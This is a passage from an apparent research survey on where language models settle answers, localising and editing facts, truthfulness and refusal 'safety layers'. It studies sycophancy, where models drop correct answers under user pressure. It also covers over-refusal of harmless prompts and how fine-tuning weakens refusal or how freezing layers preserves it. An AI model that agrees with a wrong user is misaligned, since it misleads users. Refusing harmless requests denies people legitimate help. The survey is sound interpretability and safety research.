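Belrose and colleagues found that accuracy can peak at an early layer and then collapse when a model sees worked examples with wrong answers. This extended *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), in which Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt tested 11 models on 14 text-classification datasets. They gave each model up to 40 worked examples, with labels that were either correct or consistently swapped, so that every vegetable, say, was labelled "sport". They then used the logit lens to read the model's answer to a new item at each layer.

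Up to a certain layer, prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones gave similar accuracy. Beyond it, accuracy kept rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. This "critical layer" was nearly the same across datasets for a given model. In GPT-J, it lay between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

If the late layers turn a correct earlier answer into a wrong one, removing them should raise accuracy. The table shows average accuracy for three of the models, with and without their late layers.

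| Model | False examples: full model | False examples: late layers zeroed | Correct examples: full model | Correct examples: late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so of these three models only GPT-J improved clearly. Even with its late layers zeroed, GPT-J scored 16 points lower on false examples than on correct ones, compared with 28 points lower for the full model. More than half of the drop was therefore already present by layer 16, so zeroing the later layers did not recover an early answer unaffected by the false examples.

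Halawi and colleagues traced part of the rest to attention heads in the late layers that attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Zeroing five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the gap on average and reduced accuracy on correct examples only slightly.

The lens may show correct answers in the early layers because the false labels have not yet had their full effect there. This is a simpler explanation than that the correct answer is robust in the early layers and lost only at the end, but the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

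In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They used science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user stated a wrong opinion. Using the logit lens, they found no early correct answer for the opinion to override. Through layer 16, each of the four options had a probability near 25%, whether or not the user had given an opinion. Then the probability of either the correct answer or the user's answer rose sharply.

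Patching showed that the opinion had reached the last token at an earlier layer. When the experimenters copied the activation at that token from a run without the opinion into a run with it, the correct answer began to return from about layer 12. As a control, they swapped the letters attached to two of the options and patched in the same way. This had almost no effect before layer 17, so the opinion, not the choice of letter, entered around layer 12. In this model, the misleading influence therefore came before the answer, the reverse of the order in *Overthinking the Truth*.

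The older pattern still turns up. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found a signal for the correct answer that peaked 73% of the way through the layers in Gemma-2-2B and 94% of the way through in Mistral-7B, then weakened. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such peak before the last layer.

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varied the pressure on a model's answer by attributing a wrong hint to people of differing authority, and tracked the answer letters through the layers. When the hint came from a board-certified physician, it overtook the correct answer at layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Gemma-2-9B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. In the Gemma model, the same hint from someone with less authority never overtook it. The paper concludes that authority changes how strong the override is but not where it happens. The evidence about location is weaker, since a hint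 that never overtakes the answer has no crossing point to compare. But the strength result is enough to show that one model can hold or abandon an answer depending on who disputes it, and the layer where the dispute is settled doesn't predict which it will do.

### A settling layer that fine-tuning left in place

These experiments changed the prompt, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) changed the weights in *The Hard Decision Layer*. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer, on 100 questions from each of four datasets. They call the layer where the model's final choice makes its largest jump up the ranking the hard decision layer.

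The jump was abrupt, and in Qwen3-4B it came at layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy was 26% when read from earlier layers, about what guessing would give, and 87% from layer 25 onward. In Llama-3.1-8B the jump came at layer 18 of 32 on three datasets and at layer 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Offering three or five options instead of four did not change the layer in either model.

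They then fine-tuned both models with adapters on 8,000 to 10,000 training questions per dataset and measured again.

| Model and dataset | Settling layer before and after | Final accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 18 → 18 | 80% → 86% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 18 → 18 | 59% → 65% |
| Llama, QASC | 18 → 18 | 74% → 77% |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 23 → 18 | 32% → 40% |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 25 → 25 | 86% → 86% |
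| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 25 → 25 | 61% → 69% |
| Qwen, QASC | 25 → 25 | 72% → 80% |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 25 → 25 | 41% → 42% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, and the layer where the models settled on an answer stayed the same in seven of the eight.

The exception is Llama on SuperGPQA, where the jump moved from layer 23 to layer 18, the layer where that model settles on every other dataset. Llama got only 32% of the SuperGPQA questions right before fine-tuning, not far above chance, so the jump's original position may have been poorly defined. *The Hard Decision Layer* describes the layer as invariant to fine-tuning, but this case suggests that "usually unchanged" is a better description.

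The test also used only 100 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly four or five points. Most of the individual gains could be chance, although seven rises and no falls would be unlikely if nothing had improved. The fine-tuning pushed the models toward correct answers, which they often gave already. Training a model to give wrong answers, or to stop refusing, might affect the layers differently.

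Three of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B, and their results are consistent. The correct answer becomes readable from layer 17 without interference, a physician's wrong hint prevails at layer 17, and the hard decision comes at layer 18 both before and after fine-tuning. (The difference of one may only reflect whether the count starts at 0 or 1.) The letter-swapping control suggests that around this point the model retrieves the letter for its chosen option, which it must do whether the choice is right or wrong, firm or shaky. The layer probably depends more on the multiple-choice format than on any particular answer.

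Heavier training can change the layer at which a model settles on an answer. Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, trained to follow requests and hold conversations. At each layer, Zhou measured how far the lens's prediction was from the model's final prediction. In the tuned versions, this gap stayed larger until later layers, even when Zhou compared only tokens on which the two versions ended up equally confident. Moving the MLPs of roughly the last 40% of layers from the tuned model into the base model reproduced some of the delay, while moving those of the early or middle layers did not.

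This is compatible with the adapter result, because instruction tuning is a much larger change and Zhou tracked whole distributions over ordinary tokens instead of the rank of one letter. But it complicates comparing a base model with its tuned version by prediction depth. An answer that settles later in the tuned model might be less firm, or it might just reflect a delay that affects nearly everything the model writes.

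### Comparing inputs and comparing models

Invented networks with ten layers show how prediction depth can track firmness within one model but fail to do so between models. Each network in the table starts with a score of −3, which favours a common default answer. Its layers then add evidence for the right answer, which leads once the score is above 0. The final score is the margin.

| Network and input | What the layers add | Layer after which the answer settles | Final margin |
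|---|---|---|---|
| Network P, easy input | 1 at every layer | 4 | 7 |
| Network P, hard input | 0.5 at every layer | 7 | 2 |
| Network Q, easy input | nothing in layers 1–5, then 2 at each of layers 6–10 | 7 | 7 |

Within network P, the easy input settles earlier and ends with the wider margin, because stronger evidence produces both effects. Baldock and colleagues measured this pattern. Network Q settles the easy input at layer 7, the same layer where P settles the hard one, but the easy input's margin is 7 in both networks. If fine-tuning lowered the final score by 0.1 a step, the answer for the easy input would last 70 steps in both networks, and the answer for the hard input only 20. Knowing only that an answer settled at layer 7, we could not tell whether it would last 20 steps or 70.

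A disposition such as refusal raises a further difficulty because it covers many inputs. Prediction depth might help to rank harmful prompts within one model by how soon the model would start answering them as training weakened its refusal, with the prompts where refusal settles in later layers coming first. Even a perfect ranking would not show whether the model would start answering the first prompt after ten training examples or ten thousand, because that depends on the size of the margins and how fast training reduces them, as in the two-weight model.

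No experiment described here has tested that prediction on refusals. The closest evidence again comes from image classifiers, with a different measure of difficulty. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) fine-tuned classifiers on medical scans and on photographs of birds. Images with higher error after five rounds of training tended to be forgotten faster later, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.45. The correlations were nearly as high, at 0.29 to 0.43, when the early error came from one training run and the forgetting rate from another. Difficulty therefore partly predicts which examples a network will lose first under further training, although correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained.

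## Facts and truthfulness: finding the place did not show where to make the change

Prediction depth measures where an answer settles, but correcting a wrong answer requires knowing which weights to change. Researchers have tried finding the part of the network that holds the answer and editing it there, both for single facts and for truthfulness. In both cases, edits also worked at places the localization method had not picked out, often just as well.

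### Tracing one fact

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the internal states that carry such facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times:

- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the experimenter saves the vector at every token and layer.
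- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle". The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less probable.
- In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one clean vector at a chosen token and layer and lets the later layers continue from there.

The tracing effect at that token and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

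Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The late layers also had a strong effect at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to write its answer there.

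Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs look up a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting the fact with ROME

To test this account, Meng and colleagues built an editor called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP. They treat the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory. It receives a key vector k, which identifies the subject, and returns a value vector v, which contains what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

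1. Compute the key. The experimenter places "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the MLP's inner activations at the last token of the name. The result is k*.
2. Find the value. An optimiser searches for a vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject doesn't turn into something else.
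3. Change the matrix so that it returns v* for k*:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying W_new by k* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The matrix C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other stored facts small.

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, to test ROME. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but the correct answer was still more probable in only 40.4% of cases for the similar subjects.

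Meng and colleagues then repeated the edit at other layers and tokens. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject's name and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. They had found the same region with causal tracing, and they took the agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

However, both results are averages, and averages can agree even when knowing where a particular fact is located doesn't help in editing it. Suppose half of all facts trace to layer 3 and half to layer 9, but edits work best at layer 6 for every fact. The average location is also layer 6, although no fact is located there.

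### The same comparison, one fact at a time

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact. It used GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact statements that the model completed correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT can change facts in this model by editing layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many of the 652 facts outside that range, for example in layers 1–3 and 16–20.

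For each fact, they calculated two numbers per layer, both of which normally run from 0 to 1. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoration recovers. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise, so a restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would give a tracing effect of 0.5. The rewrite score is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that an edit achieves. If an edit raises that probability from 0.01 to 0.90, the score is 0.89 / 0.99, or about 0.90.

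At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's tracing effect and how easy the fact was to edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. If it helped to edit a fact where it is located, the correlation should have been positive.

Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variance in ROME's success they could predict from the edit layer, from the tracing effect at that layer, and from both together.

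| Measure of success | Edit layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt (rewrite score) | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| New answer on rewordings | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Similar subjects left unchanged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Average of the three scores | 62.0% | 0.3% | 62.9% |

The choice of which layer to edit therefore matters a great deal, but knowing where tracing locates a fact doesn't help in making it. Editing every fact at the same early-to-middle layer works better than editing each fact at the layer where tracing locates it.

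ROME does not need a precisely chosen layer, despite the figure of 94.7%. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32. Eight layers scoring about 0.98 and one scoring about 0 would give 0.31, so nearly all of the variance seems to come from the difference between the last layer and the others. The last layer would fail because ROME writes the new value at the subject's name, and after that layer there is no attention left to copy it to the end of the prompt.

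Almost every edit at layer 6 succeeded on the edited prompt, which also left little variation for tracing to predict. Rewordings are a better test because most of the variation in their scores remains after accounting for the layer. Tracing added only 2.4 points for rewordings, so the ceiling on scores for the edited prompt can't fully explain the weak relation.

The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. It held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect knowing the location to help.

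### Four other ways to edit a fact

Causal tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, some of them closer to what tracing does. The table uses their example of the Autonomous University of Madrid, which the model correctly places in Spain. The last column gives the largest improvement from adding the tracing effect to a prediction based on the edit layer, across four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or of five.

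| Task | What the edit should achieve | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original task) | The model answers "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | The model gives the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | "Spain" becomes less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | "Spain" becomes more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | "Spain" becomes probable even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

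Tracing added almost nothing for Fact Erasure. This is perhaps the most surprising result, because erasing a fact would seem to require knowing where it is.

Tracing effects were related to editing success in Fact Forcing, which uses the same noised input and the same target as causal tracing. Fact Amplification has the same target but uses clean text, so Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noise. The relation is statistically clear but small. When they fine-tuned five layers, the choice of layer explained 63.4% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. With ROME the gain was only 0.3 points. Fact Forcing also has little practical use, since someone editing a model rarely needs it to recall a fact about a subject that noise has hidden.

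### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. A large enough addition to the residual stream at layer 6 may outweigh a fact that layers 16 to 20 supply. Similarly, in the two-weight model from the first section, a change to w2 could cancel the refusal that w1 carried, but this would not be evidence that the refusal had been stored in w2.

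Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable. But if many layers could store a fact, a successful edit at one of them doesn't show which layer stored the original. Hase and colleagues also note a problem with their explanation. Reordering a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so one would expect the point where information enters the stream to matter.

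A case study of GPT-2 XL in *KnowledgeDebugger*, by Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), fits the override explanation. Before any edit, the logit lens for "Elon Musk was born in" showed the first sign of South Africa at layer 39, with "Cape", and "South" ranked first at layer 42. They then used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany. After the edit, "Germany" ranked first from layer 24 onward, so the model did not process the new fact as it had processed the old one. Causal tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and an edit there gave similar results.

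Benz and colleagues also found that the traced location can depend on the wording of the prompt. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third phrasing. These are only individual examples, but they cast doubt on the idea that a trace finds the one layer where a fact is stored. They may help explain why tracing predicts so little about rewordings, but they don't explain the near-zero correlations on the edited prompts, where Hase and colleagues traced and edited each fact with the same wording.

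Developers of editing methods still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) selects the seven adjacent layers with the largest combined tracing effect, and finds a peak at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) instead tries MEMIT on every run of four adjacent layers and keeps the best. The best runs were layers 1–4 in Llama-3-8B and layers 7–10 in Qwen2.5-7B.

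Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the tracing effect and editing success rose and fell together across the layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. These figures compare averages over many facts, so even the 0.98 does not contradict the fact-by-fact result. Average traces can help researchers choose a region to try first, but in a model like Dream they would miss many layers where edits work.

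### Truthfulness at chosen heads and at random heads

Unlike a single fact, truthfulness covers many questions, which makes it closer to a disposition. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, had apparently located it in a small number of attention heads. Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated that work in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* and then tested whether those heads were special.

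Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's activations, and they selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

In the original edit, the experimenter subtracts each selected head's average activation for false answers from its average for true ones, scales the difference, and adds it to the head's output whenever the model writes a token. Judge models then rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score is the product of the two.

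With this edit, the selected heads beat 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), many of which had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads than it looks, because the experimenters used the same activations to select the heads and to construct the edit. If a probe can't separate true from false answers at some head, the difference between the two averages there will be mostly noise, and adding it will do little. The simple edit may therefore fail at a random head even if a better one would succeed there.

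To find a better edit, Wang and Veitch trained one. They used pairs of true and false answers, and an objective that raises the probability of the true answer relative to the false one up to a limit. In simplified form, the trained edit changes the residual stream after a layer's attention as follows:

new vector = old vector + (a · o) × (the sum of W_h b_h over the selected heads)

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, b_h is the vector that the edit adds at head h, and W_h is the matrix through which that head writes to the residual stream. The vector a determines how strongly to apply the edit, given the current activations. Training adjusts a and the selected heads' b_h, and every other b_h stays at zero.

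Wang and Veitch first trained the edit on all the heads, as an estimate of the best possible result. They then restricted it.

| Where the trained edit writes | Result |
|---|---|
| All heads | Nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness |
| The 16 heads selected by probes | About as good as all heads |
| 16 random heads | Often as good as the selected heads |
| One random head | As good as all heads in 5 of 24 draws |

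The same random sets of 16 heads had done badly with the simple edit, but the better edit removed the apparent difference between them and the selected heads. None of the five successful single heads had high probing accuracy.

The restriction to one head applies only to b_h. The vector a still takes input from all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit can depend on information from the other heads even though it writes through only one. Nonetheless, the heads that can change the model's answers do not have to be the ones where a probe can detect truthfulness.

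For 19 of the 24 heads, changing that head alone did not match tuning the whole model, so the choice of head matters, as the choice of layer does when editing facts. In both cases, localization did not show which choices work better.

### What a successful edit shows about location

Researchers often count a claim about where a behaviour sits in a model as confirmed if editing that place changes the behaviour as expected. But a successful edit is evidence for the location only if edits there are more likely to succeed than edits elsewhere.

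For facts in GPT-J, the difference is tiny. Suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time at the layer that stores a fact and 97% of the time at another layer. Someone who thought a given layer had a 50% chance of storing the fact should raise that to only 50.5% after a successful edit there.

A success at one attention head is somewhat better evidence. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads holds truthfulness, that an edit there always succeeds, and that edits elsewhere succeed in 5 cases out of 24. A success then multiplies the odds that the tested head is the right one by 4.8, which raises the probability from about 0.1% to only about 0.5%. The five successes out of 24 are also a reason to doubt that truthfulness has a single location.

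Wang and Veitch point out that "localization" can mean several things. In the weakest sense, it means only that editing a place in the model can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows by definition. In the strongest sense, it means that the place is unique, or at least necessary, for the behaviour. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads would need localization in the strongest sense, because otherwise a change elsewhere could alter the behaviour unnoticed. The same caution applies when researchers locate safety behaviour by editing it.

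One defence of causal tracing is that it shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing shows where changing the weights will alter the answer. Hase and colleagues take this view and do not conclude that the traces are wrong. Tracing revealed the importance of the last token of the subject's name, and ROME works best on average at that token. On this view, tracing can still describe how the model recalls a fact, but a successful edit does not confirm that description.

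Another reply is that the probes did find something, because the 16 selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores even with the trained edits. This advantage was smaller than with the simple edits. Multiple-choice scores are based on the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, not on the text it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it says, but they caution that the evidence is not rigorous.

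### When the located place did help

Knowing where a behaviour sits seems more useful for changing activations than for changing weights. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied simple word tasks, such as forming plurals and finding antonyms. The layers where activation patching best restored a task overlapped substantially with the layers where adding a vector for the task worked best. This is less surprising than a match with weight edits would be, because both methods change activations at a chosen layer. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) compared both kinds of change in models that generate audio. Restricting the change to the located layers improved activation steering but made a method that changes weights 21% to 25% worse on one of the main measures.

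Even for activations, finding where an error arises does not guarantee that a change there will fix it. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied long calculations that were correct except for one wrong plus or minus sign. They tested five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on matrix determinants and integration by parts. In every model, the wrong sign's lead over the correct sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. They then tried to flip the sign by subtracting one direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B this flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in the integration problems, but in Phi-4 it flipped almost none.

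Phi-4 resisted steering because about 15 of its layers contributed to the sign, and because the sign's lead over the alternative, a median of 17.8 logits, was several times larger than in the other models. This is direct evidence about robustness, but only to one kind of activation change. The decision came equally late in models that were easy to steer, so its lateness does not explain Phi-4's resistance.

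Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tested whether the layer where a behaviour is located is a good place to train. They studied models' habit of asking needless questions, such as which draft to send to Sam when there is only one. In each of five models, they found a layer where changing the activation along a single direction turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into actions. These layers were between 55% and 81% of the way through the networks.

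They then trained two adapters on the same corrections, one limited to a band around the located layer and the other covering all layers. To pass, an adapter had to sharply reduce the needless questions without stopping the model from asking when a request really was ambiguous or harming its general abilities. They repeated the whole procedure three times for each model except Gemma.

| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
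|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 | passed 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | passed 0 of 1 | passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, the narrow adapter succeeded, while the broad one made the model ask too few legitimate questions. In Gemma, the narrow adapter taught the model never to ask. Widening the adapter to 18 of Gemma's 26 layers solved the problem, which suggests that the narrow adapter had enough capacity to learn the rule "don't ask" but not "ask only when the request is ambiguous".

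Zavattari and colleagues wrote down two rules for predicting which adapter would perform best before testing the rules on new models. One rule used the similarity between the direction for asking and a direction for general style, and the other used the depth of the located layer. Both rules failed. The depth rule predicted that a narrow adapter in the middle layers would make the model lose too many legitimate questions, but in the deciding run on Phi-4 the loss stayed within the limit.

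### Easy to change is not the same as quick to fade

All of these studies measure how readily researchers can change a behaviour at a particular place, but none continued to train the models after the edit, so they don't measure how long the behaviour would last under further training. The choice of layers may matter more for how long it lasts. In work on removing knowledge, for example, edits were more durable when researchers placed them according to the mechanism of recall.

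The two-weight model shows why a success score can't tell us how well an edit will withstand later training. In model A, w1 is 3, so setting w2 to −4 brings the sum of the weights to −1, which is below 0 and ends refusal. Setting w2 to −8 instead brings the sum to −5 and also ends refusal. Both edits change the same weight and succeed completely. But if later training pushes the model back toward refusing by raising the sum by 0.2 a step, it cancels the smaller edit after 5 steps and the larger one only after 25.

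## The claim that aligned models have "safety layers"

In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied chat models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, which they call aligned models. They report that a small group of consecutive layers in the middle of each model is crucial for telling malicious requests from ordinary ones, and that holding these layers fixed during fine-tuning largely preserves refusal. They have separate evidence for these two claims, the first about layer position and the second about robustness to further training.

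### Where the similarity curves part

The first step compares how a model represents ordinary and harmful questions. Li, Yao and colleagues took 100 of each and recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt after every layer. All the prompts use the same chat template and end in the same token, so any difference between two prompts' vectors at the same layer must come from what attention has brought in from earlier tokens.

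They then drew random pairs of questions and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Some pairs contained two ordinary questions, and others contained an ordinary question and a harmful one. Li, Yao and colleagues averaged the similarity for each kind of pair at every layer, converted the two averages to angles, and took the difference between the angles. For example, if two ordinary questions are 40° apart on average at some layer, and an ordinary and a harmful question are 55° apart, the gap at that layer is 15°.

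In all four models that Li, Yao and colleagues tested, the two curves stayed close together for the first few layers, separated quickly over the next layers, and then kept a steady distance. They interpret the layers where the curves separate as the place where the model detects malicious intent. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison and concludes that the gap "directly validates the existence of safety layers".

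The gap is not enough to establish that. Harmful questions also differ from ordinary ones in topic and wording, and a similar gap might appear between any two consistently different groups of prompts, such as recipes and legal questions.

Comparing aligned models with base models is a better test, because base models process topic and wording but have had no safety training. Li, Yao and colleagues ran the same analysis on the base versions of three of the models; the fourth, Phi-3, has no public base version. In seminar slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Baek says the results suggest that the safety layers emerge from alignment and are not a general property of language models. But *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that trained probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts in base models, so alignment may enlarge a distinction that already exists.

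### Setting the edges of the band

The similarity curves give only a rough range of layers. To find exact edges, Li, Yao and colleagues used over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They assumed that strengthening the safety layers would make a model refuse more of these questions. The procedure has four steps:

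1. Start with the layers where the similarity curves separate.
2. Multiply all the weights in those layers by a constant, and count how many of 731 harmless questions the model refuses.
3. Extend the range by one layer, scale the weights again and recount.
4. Place the edge where the number of refusals peaks.

Adding a layer to the scaled range should raise the number of refusals if the layer contributes to safety and lower it if the layer is unrelated, because the safety layers then make up a smaller share of the amplified weights. For example, if scaling layers 6–11 leads to 300 refusals, layers 6–12 to 320 and layers 6–13 to 310, the upper edge is layer 12. For Phi-3 the scaling constant was 0.8, which weakens the layers, so the edge is where refusals are fewest.

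Baek lists the bands that resulted.

| Model | Layers in the model | Safety layers | As a fraction of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32 | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32 | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 |
| Gemma-2B-it | 18 | 6–11 | 0.33–0.61 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 32 | 11–15 | 0.34–0.47 |

"Middle" is a loose description, since three of the four bands end before the halfway point. The procedure counts only refusals of harmless questions, so it finds the layers that, when amplified, make a model most over-cautious. These may not be the layers that matter most when someone asks for help with a real crime.

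### Fine-tuning around the band

Li, Yao and colleagues then proposed Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which holds the weights of the safety layers fixed and trains the rest. The abstract of the first version of *Safety Layers of Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) covered ordinary training data and backdoor data that are not themselves malicious. Baek lists ordinary, "implicit" attack, backdoor and openly harmful data in the published tests. Models trained with SPPFT gave harmful answers much less often than models trained with all weights free to change, and they did about as well on the task they were learning.

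Unlike most localization studies, this one measures robustness to fine-tuning directly. But a better result than full fine-tuning does not show that the position of the frozen layers was responsible. Training fewer weights can itself slow the loss of refusal, as in the two-weight model. To credit the location, an experimenter would have to freeze the same number of layers elsewhere and find that refusal survives less well. Published reports on freezing also conflict, as Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*

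### The edges move when the prompts change

Li, Su and colleagues also tried to reproduce the bands. They ran the first step, the similarity analysis, with the original harmful questions and with nine new sets, and the curves separated at nearly the same layers every time.

Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce the second step. The original code for counting refusals was not available, so they used GPT-4 to identify refusals, and its judgements agreed closely with a human's on a sample of answers. They could not match the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model. In Phi-3, refusals seemed to be fewest when the scaled range extended to the last layer, which would put the upper edge there instead of at layer 15.

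They then scaled the same layers with two further sets of 731 harmless questions. They kept the lower edge where the first step had set it, so the test concerns only the upper edge. In Llama 2, where the published upper edge is layer 14, refusals peaked when the range ended at layer 16, 20, 24 or 29, depending partly on the questions. In Llama 3, where the published edge is layer 12, the peaks were at 13, 16 and 28. Gemma's curve on the original questions was too smooth to show a clear edge.

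These differences would matter to anyone freezing these bands to protect a model. In Llama 3, which has 32 layers, a band starting at layer 6 would mean freezing 8 layers if it ended at layer 13, and 23 if it ended at layer 28.

*SLDR* (2026), which describes a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, may help explain the multiple peaks. It measures each layer's effect and finds that strengthening some layers increases refusal while strengthening others decreases it. If so, the number of refusals can rise and fall several times as the range grows. A peak is then where the combined effects of many layers produce the most refusals, and it need not mark the end of a group of safety layers.

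Li, Su and colleagues found that methods that select individual weights or neurons similarly depend on the prompts. They used each method to locate a "safety region" with each of ten sets of harmful prompts, then divided the number of components found in all ten regions by the number found in at least one. This ratio would be 1 if the regions were identical. For the method that Wei and colleagues had used to find the 3% of weights that matter for safety alone, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the model, the scoring rule and the share of weights selected. For a method that selects neurons, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. When they excluded components that also matter for ordinary tasks, the ratios fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 for weights and between 0.14 and 0.19 for neurons.

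This is a strict measure, because a weight that appears in nine of the ten regions counts as a disagreement. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so the methods find some shared structure. But the region depends on which harmful prompts the researchers use. Nine of the prompt sets came from one source. In a test with the neuron method on Llama 3, adding the last of these nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, but adding the one set from a different source last reduced it by 23.7%.

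### Transplanting refusal into an unaligned model

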